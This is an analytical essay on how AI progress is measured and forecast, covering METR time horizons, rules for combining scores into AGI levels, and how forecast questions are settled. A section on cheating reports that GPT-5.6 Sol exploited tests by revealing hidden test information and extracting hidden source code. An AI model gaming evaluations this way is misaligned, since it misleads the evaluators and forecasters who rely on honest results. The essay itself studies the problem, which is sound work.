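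The growth rates may also have diverged since METR made that comparison. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide in AI agents' abilities. The agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, acting without being noticed and anticipating an opponent.

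In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research, including some tasks that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models' failure at designing evaluations is consistent with the idea that longer tasks are harder, because a good evaluation can take a researcher a long time to design. The philosophical arguments are a better test. Scoring one presumably takes a person minutes or hours, yet models did worse than people when the best time horizons on software tasks were at least 16 hours. That suggests the lack of a clear right answer affects difficulty separately from length. But the result doesn't show how far behind the models are, since doing worse than people could mean a narrow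 loss or a complete failure.

Reinforcement learning may explain this, since it works best where a computer can check the answers. Feedback on the choice of a new research direction comes much more slowly, and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good. Lee notes that such disagreement is common in ordinary workplaces, where goals can also change mid-project. Without an agreed standard for success, researchers can't determine a 50% success rate from which to calculate a horizon. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed.

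### What OpenAI's and Google's data show

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses AI companies' records of their own research instead of looking for better benchmarks. He argues that the real work AI can complete is far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that its length is growing more slowly.

Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI (16 minutes at 80% success) and 41-fold gap at Google (nine minutes) imply benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours. METR didn't measure these horizons; Naam estimated them from scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Using the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart instead shrinks the gaps to 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. This comparison probably understates the difference, because Mythos Preview is older than the AI OpenAI was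 using in October.

Some of the gap also comes from whose time is used. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, and Naam says a specialist might work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such a specialist, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold, so this difference could explain most of the gap but, as Naam notes, not all of it.

The curve that gave a 50% horizon from OpenAI's published success rates also gives an 80% horizon, which allows a rough check on Naam's claims.

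| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures agree with Naam on the level and the slow growth, but they are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend the fitted curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, which would have raised the 80% horizon to 24 minutes and given a doubling time of less than eight months.

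Naam had more data, since he used OpenAI's monthly figures, though his adjustments for faulty tasks and tools add some uncertainty. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports. Google published results for only one period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, so they can't show growth. The nine-minute figure is Naam's reading of Google's chart. His claim that horizons are much shorter on real work is therefore better supported than his claim that they grow more slowly. At 50% success, horizon growth at OpenAI was close to METR's long-run trend.

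Changes in what researchers ask AI to do could distort the growth rate in either direction. OpenAI warned that such changes might explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learned to delegate tasks that suited AI, its ability grew more slowly than its success rate. But OpenAI had also reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

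Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI gives some rates for specific tasks, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories.

| Work at OpenAI | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
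| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Task length might explain some of the difference between 79% and 25%, because monitoring a training run could involve many quick checks. On the October curve, though, length would explain the whole difference only if the coding tasks took people about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. That could be true if the checks take 12 minutes and the coding takes a full working day. Comparing success rates on different kinds of work of the same length would show whether length is the full explanation.

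Findings from Anthropic, including the acceleration METR measured there, might seem to contradict Naam. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's most capable internal model also said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

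Naam and the employees could both be right, because he measures what AI can finish alone, while they described what they could achieve with its help. At busy times, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once. Someone who supervises several agents can benefit greatly from systems that reliably complete only short tasks. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. A short horizon on real work therefore weakens forecasts of AI doing research alone more than forecasts of AI speeding up human researchers.

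### A month of reading and a month of research

In 2023, two years before METR published its chart, commenters on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* raised the problem that tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for AI. One thought a month of original research would be far harder for AI than a month spent summarising a very long book.

He argued that the difference lies in what a person learns during the month. He had to study his unusual lidar design for weeks before he could say, within seconds, what would happen with a less powerful laser and suggest ways around the problems. An expert such as the physicist Edward Witten can likewise answer questions about string theory instantly by drawing on years of thought. On a scale of human time, these answers look like very short tasks, even though the 2023 AI models couldn't produce them.

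Ngo replied that the comparison should include preparation time, which makes designing the lidar a one-month task that requires a 1-month AGI. He considered it unfair to test AI only on the questions a particular expert had been studying, since GPT-4 would also know things about lidar that the expert didn't. This answers the quick-answer objection to the t-AGI scale, but the book and the lidar are still not equally hard.

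The commenter preferred to measure how much training someone who had already read the entire internet would need for a task. Ngo objected that people need no training to finish a long video game, summarise a book or spend a month planning an event, yet the AI of 2023 couldn't do any of these. Training time would therefore rank some tasks that are difficult for AI as easy, just as working time does. A month of original research involves both the obstacle that working time identifies, staying on course for a long time, and the one that training time identifies, learning something that nobody has written down.

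Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers have since described how much AI contributes to original work. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas, which AI helped to implement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

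## How an uneven profile becomes one level

An AI system can handle a month's worth of reading well but do poorly at a month's worth of research. To give such a system a single level, testers need an aggregation rule, which is a formula or convention that combines many results into one. The choice of rule can change the system's level, or move a forecast by years, without any change in the system's abilities.

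### Counting the tasks it passes

Morris and colleagues use a share rule, under which a system has a level if it performs at that level on a large enough share of tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system reaches these percentiles among skilled adults:

95, 95, 92, 90, 80, 70, 60, 55, 30, 10

Competent AGI requires the 50th percentile, which the system reaches on eight tasks. Expert AGI requires the 90th, which it reaches on four.

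| Share of tasks required | Score that decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 | Expert |
| 60% | 70 | Competent |
| 80% | 55 | Competent |
| 90% | 30 | Emerging |

Applying the share rule means ranking the scores from best to worst and taking the one at the required position. Morris and colleagues mention 90% only as an example of a rule they hesitate to set. They also write that, for practical purposes, people can credit a system with a level if it passes "the majority" of the test, including tasks the testers add later. This system is Competent AGI under a majority rule but Emerging AGI under a 90% rule.

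A share rule counts only whether each score reaches the threshold. Raising the worst score from the 10th percentile to the 49th would not change the system's level, but raising the other failing score from the 30th to the 50th would make the system Competent under the 90% rule. The system could also meet that rule without improving if testers added ten tasks similar to its best ones, because it would then pass 18 of 20. The rule also treats all failures alike, so unless testers make some tasks compulsory, the two failed tasks could be trivial or could be learning and memory.

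### Four kinds of average

An average takes account of how high or low each score is. The most common averages are all cases of one formula, the power mean:

**M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)**

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p is an exponent the tester chooses. The lower p is, the more a weak score pulls down the result. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0.

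| Average | p | How to calculate it | Result for scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | add the scores and divide by n | 50 |
| Geometric | 0 | multiply the scores and take the nth root | 30 |
| Harmonic | −1 | divide n by the sum of 1/score | 18 |
| Minimum | −∞ | take the lowest score | 10 |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten domain scores, which on a scale from 0 to 100 are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 40, 40, 60, 30 and, for memory storage, 0. The table shows each average for these scores and for the same scores with memory storage raised.

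| Average | Memory storage at 0 | at 1 | at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 30 |

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its mean 0 however well it does in the other nine domains. A score of 1 out of 100 for memory storage would raise the mean to 39. But Hendrycks and colleagues publish whole points out of ten, which aren't precise enough to distinguish 0 from 4 out of 100. With a 4, the geometric mean would be 44.

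All four averages equal 100 only when every domain has full marks, so the choice of average affects how close a system appears to AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but not whether it qualifies. Aguilera Briones makes a similar distinction. The systems in the 2025 study clearly fall short, because the definition requires matching an educated adult across the whole profile, but whoever applies the definition still chooses the weights and the aggregation rule.

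### A score for balance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The proposed alternative avoids choosing a single exponent. It takes the power mean at every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

**coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1**

The coherence score is the average height of the curve on a graph of M(p) against p. A system with equal scores everywhere has a flat curve, so its coherence score equals its arithmetic mean. An uneven system's curve drops towards the left, so its coherence score is lower than its arithmetic mean.

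| Model | Arithmetic | p = 0.5 | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati uses 58 for GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues' current total. For the geometric mean of 16, Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive floor, because a single zero would make the result 0. With the current domain scores, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15, and a floor of one hundredth gives 39. The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor and would be about 22 instead of 24 without it.

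Fourati argues against compensation, in which high scores offset low ones, because abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and a complicated machine can do no more than its weakest part allows. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that an AI with a total of 90% but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Without the floor, that AI's coherence score would be about 36%.

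GPT-5's scores count against the strongest version of the argument, that a missing ability holds back everything else. It got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, so a missing ability evidently holds back only work that needs it, such as a project lasting several weeks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that whether a strength may offset a weakness depends on what the score is for. A law firm can't accept a memo that cites a case nobody can find just because the system that wrote it is excellent at arithmetic. Letting strengths offset weaknesses may be acceptable in a general description of progress.

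Fourati also notes that the coherence scores resemble results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because a test score depends on how hard the designers made the test, and an easier test could have matched the arithmetic means just as well.

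### When one weakness decides the result

The same method works on any set of scores, and Fourati applies it to 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro comes out best, with a coherence score of 67%. Two of the other models swap places depending on the average:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 42 | 17 |

GPT-5.1 falls behind mainly because of two tests. It scored 3.5% to Sonnet's 36.2% on a test of understanding computer screens, and 1.0% to Sonnet's 1.6% on a set of very hard competition mathematics problems. The 0.6-point gap in mathematics hardly matters in practice, but closing it alone would raise GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from 11 to 14. An average that penalizes low scores this heavily works best when they reflect real gaps in ability, but here the low mathematics score partly reflects problems that were too hard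 for both models.

The choice of average would matter little if all models had the same strengths. Krakauer's preliminary analysis in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) suggests that their strengths have become less alike. Reynolds reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to identify a second factor with confidence.

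Strict averages also make progress look sudden. Fourati imagines a "GPT-6" that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 instead of 0 for memory storage. With the current domain scores and no floor, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while the coherence score would rise from 22 to 54. Raising the memory storage score from 0 to just 1 would bring the coherence score to 36.

Extending the trend in a coherence score can give a misleading date. A straight line through Fourati's coherence scores of 7 and 24 reaches 100% in mid-2036, compared with early 2029 for the arithmetic means. But if the next model had some long-term memory, its coherence score could rise more in one release than in the previous two and a half years, and the 2036 date would be badly wrong. It makes more sense to forecast when each weak ability will improve and then recalculate the score.

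### Minimum gates

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a scale on which a system has to pass every gate to reach a level. Chojecki groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and the procedure has two steps:

1. In each family, take the system's worst test result.
2. Give the system a level only if its worst result in every family meets that level's threshold.

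The result must also hold when testers vary the tests within set limits. Chojecki doesn't give numerical thresholds or score any real system, so the example below uses invented numbers. In it, Level 2 requires a score of 40 in every family, and Level 3 requires 60.

| Family | First test | Second test | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Memory | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Tool use | 90 | 75 | 75 |

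This system is at Level 2. Another 15 points on the second memory test would take it to Level 3, and gains on other tests alone would not raise its level. If the rule used each family's average instead of its worst result, memory would score 52.5 and the system would still be at Level 2. The 15 points it needs could then come from either memory test.

Gates still leave some averaging. Chojecki defines the score on each test as an average over its tasks, so a system can fail one kind of task entirely and still pass the gate if it does well on the rest of the test.

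A system can also fail a gate through bad luck. If a system is good enough to pass ten gates but random variation gives it an independent 5% chance of failing each one, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. Burnell and colleagues face this problem when they describe a system that beats the median person, or 99% of people, on all ten of their faculties. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to calculate, a difficulty that also applies to a system's minimum score across the faculties.

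### Weights that nobody chose

METR's time horizon is also an aggregate, although it is expressed in hours. METR fits a single curve to a model's results on a suite of tasks, so the horizon depends on the mix of tasks in the suite.

Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour coding tasks but only 20% of two-hour tasks that need research judgment. The table assumes that for every mixture of the two kinds of task, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5.

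| Mixture of tasks | Success at two hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% judgment | 68% | 7.4 hours |
| half and half | 50% | 2 hours |
| 20% coding, 80% judgment | 32% | 33 minutes |

The time horizon is compensatory too. If the model improved to 100% on the coding tasks and stayed at 20% on the others, its horizon on the evenly mixed suite would double to about four hours. A reader who saw only that number couldn't tell that the model's judgment hadn't improved.

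Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Reynolds points out that parts of a test that vary more can contribute more to differences in the total. If every model scores between 88 and 92 on knowledge but anywhere from 0 to 100 on vision, vision will almost entirely determine their ranking, even if both have the same weight. Putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 100 also doesn't make them comparable, because five more points in law may represent a much bigger improvement than five more in mathematics.

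### Weighting by pay

Economic weights at least have a clear meaning. Morris and colleagues consider economic value a possible measure of AGI, but they doubt that it covers abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Economic weights can also be based on either hours or money, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two systems.

Suppose a company pays each week for 100 hours of customer support at $20 an hour and 40 hours of engineering at $100 an hour. System A can do 80% of the support work and 20% of the engineering. System B can do 30% of the support work and 60% of the engineering.

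| Weighting | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work equally | 50% | 45% |
| By hours | 63% | 39% |
| By pay | 40% | 50% |

System A leads when work is weighted by hours because most of the hours go to support, and System B leads when work is weighted by pay because engineering costs twice as much in total. If engineers' pay fell to $50 an hour, the company would spend the same amount on each kind of work, and System A would lead by pay as well, 50% to 45%, even though neither system had changed. Fixing the weights at one year's wages, as Davidson did, avoids such reversals.

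### Redrawing the boundaries

Under most rules, the level also depends on how the test divides up abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as two domains. If these were merged into one domain, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5 would get 20 for memory. Its arithmetic mean over the nine domains would rise slightly, from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54 because no domain would have a score of zero.

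Splitting domains has the opposite effect. Fourati recalculated several of GPT-5's domain scores from the narrower abilities within them.

| Domain | Published score | Unweighted mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 60 | 33 | near 0 |
| Vision | 40 | 29 | near 0 |
| Reasoning | 70 | 70 | 5 |

Of the five abilities that make up reasoning, GPT-5 scored zero only on working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is worth one point out of 100 in the overall total. Fourati concludes that the published domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is probably too high for GPT-5. But the calculation is at least as good evidence that a strict average, applied at a fine enough level of detail, would put nearly every system close to zero, because almost any broad ability contains some narrow skill that a system lacks. Many people would do badly too, since few adults are competent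 at everything from calculus to judging musical pitch.

A strict rule is therefore only as good as the argument for its categories. A forecaster who uses one should include only categories that a system needs, and should keep the list fixed until the forecast ends.

### How a developer could game each rule

A company could exploit each of these rules to raise its score without making its product more useful. With an arithmetic mean, it could work on whichever domain was easiest to improve and ignore the hard ones. With a share rule, it could concentrate on tasks just below the line. With a geometric mean or coherence score, it could gain a lot by getting any result above zero in a missing ability, even a useless one.

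Gates are harder to game by adding tests, because an extra test can't raise the minimum score. A company would try to remove the hardest test or argue for a lower threshold. With a time horizon or an economic weighting, it could most easily influence which tasks go into the suite or which wages set the weights. Private test questions and an independent choice of tasks help against most of these tactics. Publishing the rule before the results are in also helps, because it prevents a company from picking the average that gives its model the best result.

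### Choosing a rule

| Purpose | Suitable rule | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that a system has reached a level | share rule | the share, the task list and any compulsory tasks |
| Following broad progress over time | arithmetic mean | the domains and their weights |
| Checking whether abilities are balanced | coherence score | the domains and the treatment of zeros |
| Approving a system for work where one failure is serious | minimum gates | each threshold and the allowance for error |
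| Tracking how long the tasks are that AI can finish | time horizon | the mixture of tasks |
| Estimating how much paid work AI can do | economic weights | hours or pay, and the year |

The whole profile should accompany any single number when a score is close to zero, when two reasonable rules disagree, or when readers have different uses in mind. An employer, for example, needs to know whether a system has the abilities that a particular job requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes rating how much of each of 18 abilities a task demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that only a small minority of people have), and comparing those demands directly with the system's profile. A system with weak memory could be suitable for a job that doesn't require memory.

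Even a profile can conceal changes within each ability. In one set of 32 comparisons that Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the typical change in a model's average score was under one point. Anyone who relies on particular answers also needs the results for individual questions.

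Forecasts for each ability also don't determine the forecast for a level. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten abilities a 90% chance of passing its gate by 2030. The chance that all ten pass is about 35% if the abilities develop independently, but 90% if they all pass or fail together. A forecaster who publishes a profile should therefore give a separate probability for the overall level.

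## How graded forecasts are settled

A forecast that AI has a 35% chance of passing all ten gates by 2030 can only be scored if people can tell, in 2030, whether a system passed them. The question's writer has to decide beforehand how to determine this. That takes a lot of rules, because testers revise their tests and AI systems sometimes cheat on them.

### A question with its rules written out

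A question has to name its measure exactly, because "Astra's time horizon" could refer to either of two measures. When METR measures a time horizon, models can reason at length and use tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that Astra has to answer without writing out its reasoning, and puts Astra's 50% horizon on them at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel about METR's 80% horizon. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest one to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. For an eight-hour horizon, superforecasters gave even odds by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. A question about the same milestone, with an earlier deadline, could read:

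**Will an AI model released to the public by 31 March 2027 have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite?**

| What to fix | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | METR's central estimate, calculated with the method it used on 1 December 2026 |
| Evaluator | METR only; developers' own figures don't count |
| Tools and spending | METR's choice of test software and its usual limits on text and time, with no human help |
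| Cheating | attempts that METR judges to be cheating count as failures |
| Deadline | METR has until 30 June 2027 to publish, and corrections count until 31 July |
| Lower bounds | "at least nine hours" means yes; if the best result is a lower bound under eight hours, the question is void |
| New suite | a result from another suite counts after conversion, using the median change among at least five models tested on both |
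| Measurement stops | if no model has reached eight hours and METR has published no result for any model released after 1 October 2026, the question is void |
| Judge | a named person with no stake in an AI company, who publishes the reasons for the decision |

When a question is void, nobody gets a score. This is better than counting a missing result as "no", which would make the forecast partly a prediction of METR's workload. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and it had skipped Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 when it last explained its policy. It also didn't add Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, until mid-April, so the sample question allows three months between a model's release and the deadline for its result.

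A forecast question about METR's time horizons has to specify how the curve is fitted, because a few failures on very easy tasks can distort it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could now fall more steeply, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, so a question that specifies 80% but not the curve can leave the answer uncertain by a factor of two.

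### When the published figure changes

Suppose someone had asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of more than five hours.

| Source of the figure | 50% horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | no |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | yes |
| Version 1.1 after the March 2026 correction | about 4.9 hours | no |

The last figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as it stood in October. All the figures are for the same model. The March correction removed a penalty that METR had mistakenly applied to steep curves. This change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

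Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* lets people bet on whether the longest horizon METR measures by the end of the year will exceed each of several thresholds, from six to 50 hours. The rules allow early settlement once a model passes a threshold. If METR published a horizon of 14 hours and then lowered it by 20%, to about 11, the market could already have paid out on "over 12 hours". The rules could fairly use either the first published figure or the figure on closing day, but they have to specify which.

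A new suite can also leave a question unanswered. In January METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had results on the original suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. A forecast about Grok 4's horizon on version 1.1 would have had no result to settle it.

### Cheating and the top of the scale

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic test software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

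| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The standard rule may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

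On the Manifold market, a horizon of 11.3 hours would settle no thresholds beyond those Opus 4.6 had already settled, while 71 hours would settle every threshold up to 50 hours. The market's short rules don't cover cheating, so a judge would have to decide whether any of these figures was a horizon "as measured by METR". Even a clear rule wouldn't fully solve the problem, because METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

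Version 1.1 also has few tasks longer than 16 hours and none longer than 30, so settling a question about a 50-hour horizon means extrapolating a curve beyond the data. Near the top of the range, a few tasks can decide the result. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, almost entirely because it did well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, so the success may well be real, but those problems would still decide a question with a ten-hour threshold.

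A comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* describes a rough poll of METR staff. They gave a 68% chance that the best 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported something comparable. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

### Two scores on one test

Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. A forecast that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2026 would be wrong by the first score and right by the second. ARC Prize uses the first score to compare models because it tests them all with the same software. The second may be a better guide to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. Whoever writes the forecast question has to decide whether it covers models or complete systems.

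In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. By September at least one AI had solved each of those 43 problems, with Astra solving the last, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Suppose seven of the original 50 problems had wrong answers in the key. A system that solved every problem correctly would then score only 86%, and a forecast that AI would reach 90% would fail. Correcting the key would fix this for new forecasting questions, but a question that named the original version of the test would still use the wrong answers.

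### Who can certify "Competent AGI"

Organisations publish time horizons and test scores, but nobody has that role for the levels of AGI. Morris and colleagues rated some systems themselves, but Aguilera Briones finds that they didn't appoint anyone to certify new ones, provide for outside checks or appeals, or publish a procedure for revising the levels. If Google DeepMind announced that a model was Competent AGI and a rival denied it, neither would have recognised authority to settle the matter.

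OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree on who would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, because some of Microsoft's contractual rights depended on it. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI initially had the power to decide. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement that OpenAI had built AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again without saying why, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. A forecaster can't renegotiate a question after people have answered it, so the panel that settles it has to be in place from the start.

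Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for examining claims that AGI has arrived, based on design science, a research method for building and evaluating tools for practical problems:

1. State the definition behind the claim, including the tasks and the people used for comparison.
2. Rate the definition low, partial or high on the five criteria that the levels of AGI went through, and give written reasons.
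3. Record separately who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules.
4. Publish all of this without combining it into one score.

Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could succeed under a definition based on performance at chosen tasks. It failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires AI to match a well-educated adult in every domain. The result was unclear under OpenAI's economic definition, because nobody had shown that AI could replace most workers.

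The procedure shows what people must agree on before they can reach a verdict, but someone still has to choose the definition and appoint the judges.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried using a panel's future opinion as the answer. Its report on the first results is Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, at no more than the cost of a human professional and usually at least as reliably:

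- **Slow:** AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI progress falls between the other two.
- **Rapid:** AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

The institute asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute then reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

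In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that predicting 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" doesn't reveal how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

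titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is:

**0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%**

That is the expert's best answer under the institute's scoring, which penalises the squared error. If the scoring penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely outcome.

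With the same expectations of how the panel would vote, an expert who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An expert who expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 5% if it didn't would give rapid progress about a 33% chance. The published 23% could therefore come from very different beliefs about AI. Some respondents probably answered a different question from the one asked, and titotal reports that one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it.

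Bouchard also criticised the choice of scenarios. The slow one already includes a lot of progress, and the panelists had no option for anything slower. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A co-author of the report replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, that more scenarios would make the survey longer, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the complaint about the missing option, but it doesn't show that calling so much progress "slow" had no effect on the answers. Testing that would require giving other people a differently worded version of the question.

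In response to the main criticism, the institute conceded that its wording was wrong but defended the question. Its staff told titotal that they wanted a forecast they could score, and that people in 2030 might disagree about which scenario had happened. They also trusted the panel's collective judgment more than any one expert's, and thought the wording error had little effect on the report's five main findings. By early December 2025 they had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

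An expert's prediction of a vote is a poor substitute for that expert's opinion of AI, though the institute was right to want a result it could check. titotal suggests asking for both the opinion and the prediction. Experts would first give the chance of each scenario, then either the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice or the share of the panel that will agree if it happens. The institute could score the predictions about the panel and use the first answers to report what experts believe.

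### Dated questions have some of the same faults

Votes can also settle dated questions, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question and Metaculus's "first general" question. Both ask about a yes-or-no outcome, which avoids confusing a vote share with a probability, but the voters could still be wrong. A faulty answer key in one of the tests Metaculus uses could also delay the recorded date of "AGI", just as it could delay the recorded date of a level.

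The faults of a graded scale are often easier to measure than those of a single arrival date. Lowering a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days. A dispute over what counts as AGI can change the arrival date by decades, but some disputes over graded measures are large too. The difference between horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours for Sol is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the same rate.

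### Which remedies help

**Frozen suites**, which are fixed sets of tasks, suit questions that close within a year or so. Over longer periods, the tasks become too easy or their answers leak into training data, and any errors in the tasks remain uncorrected.

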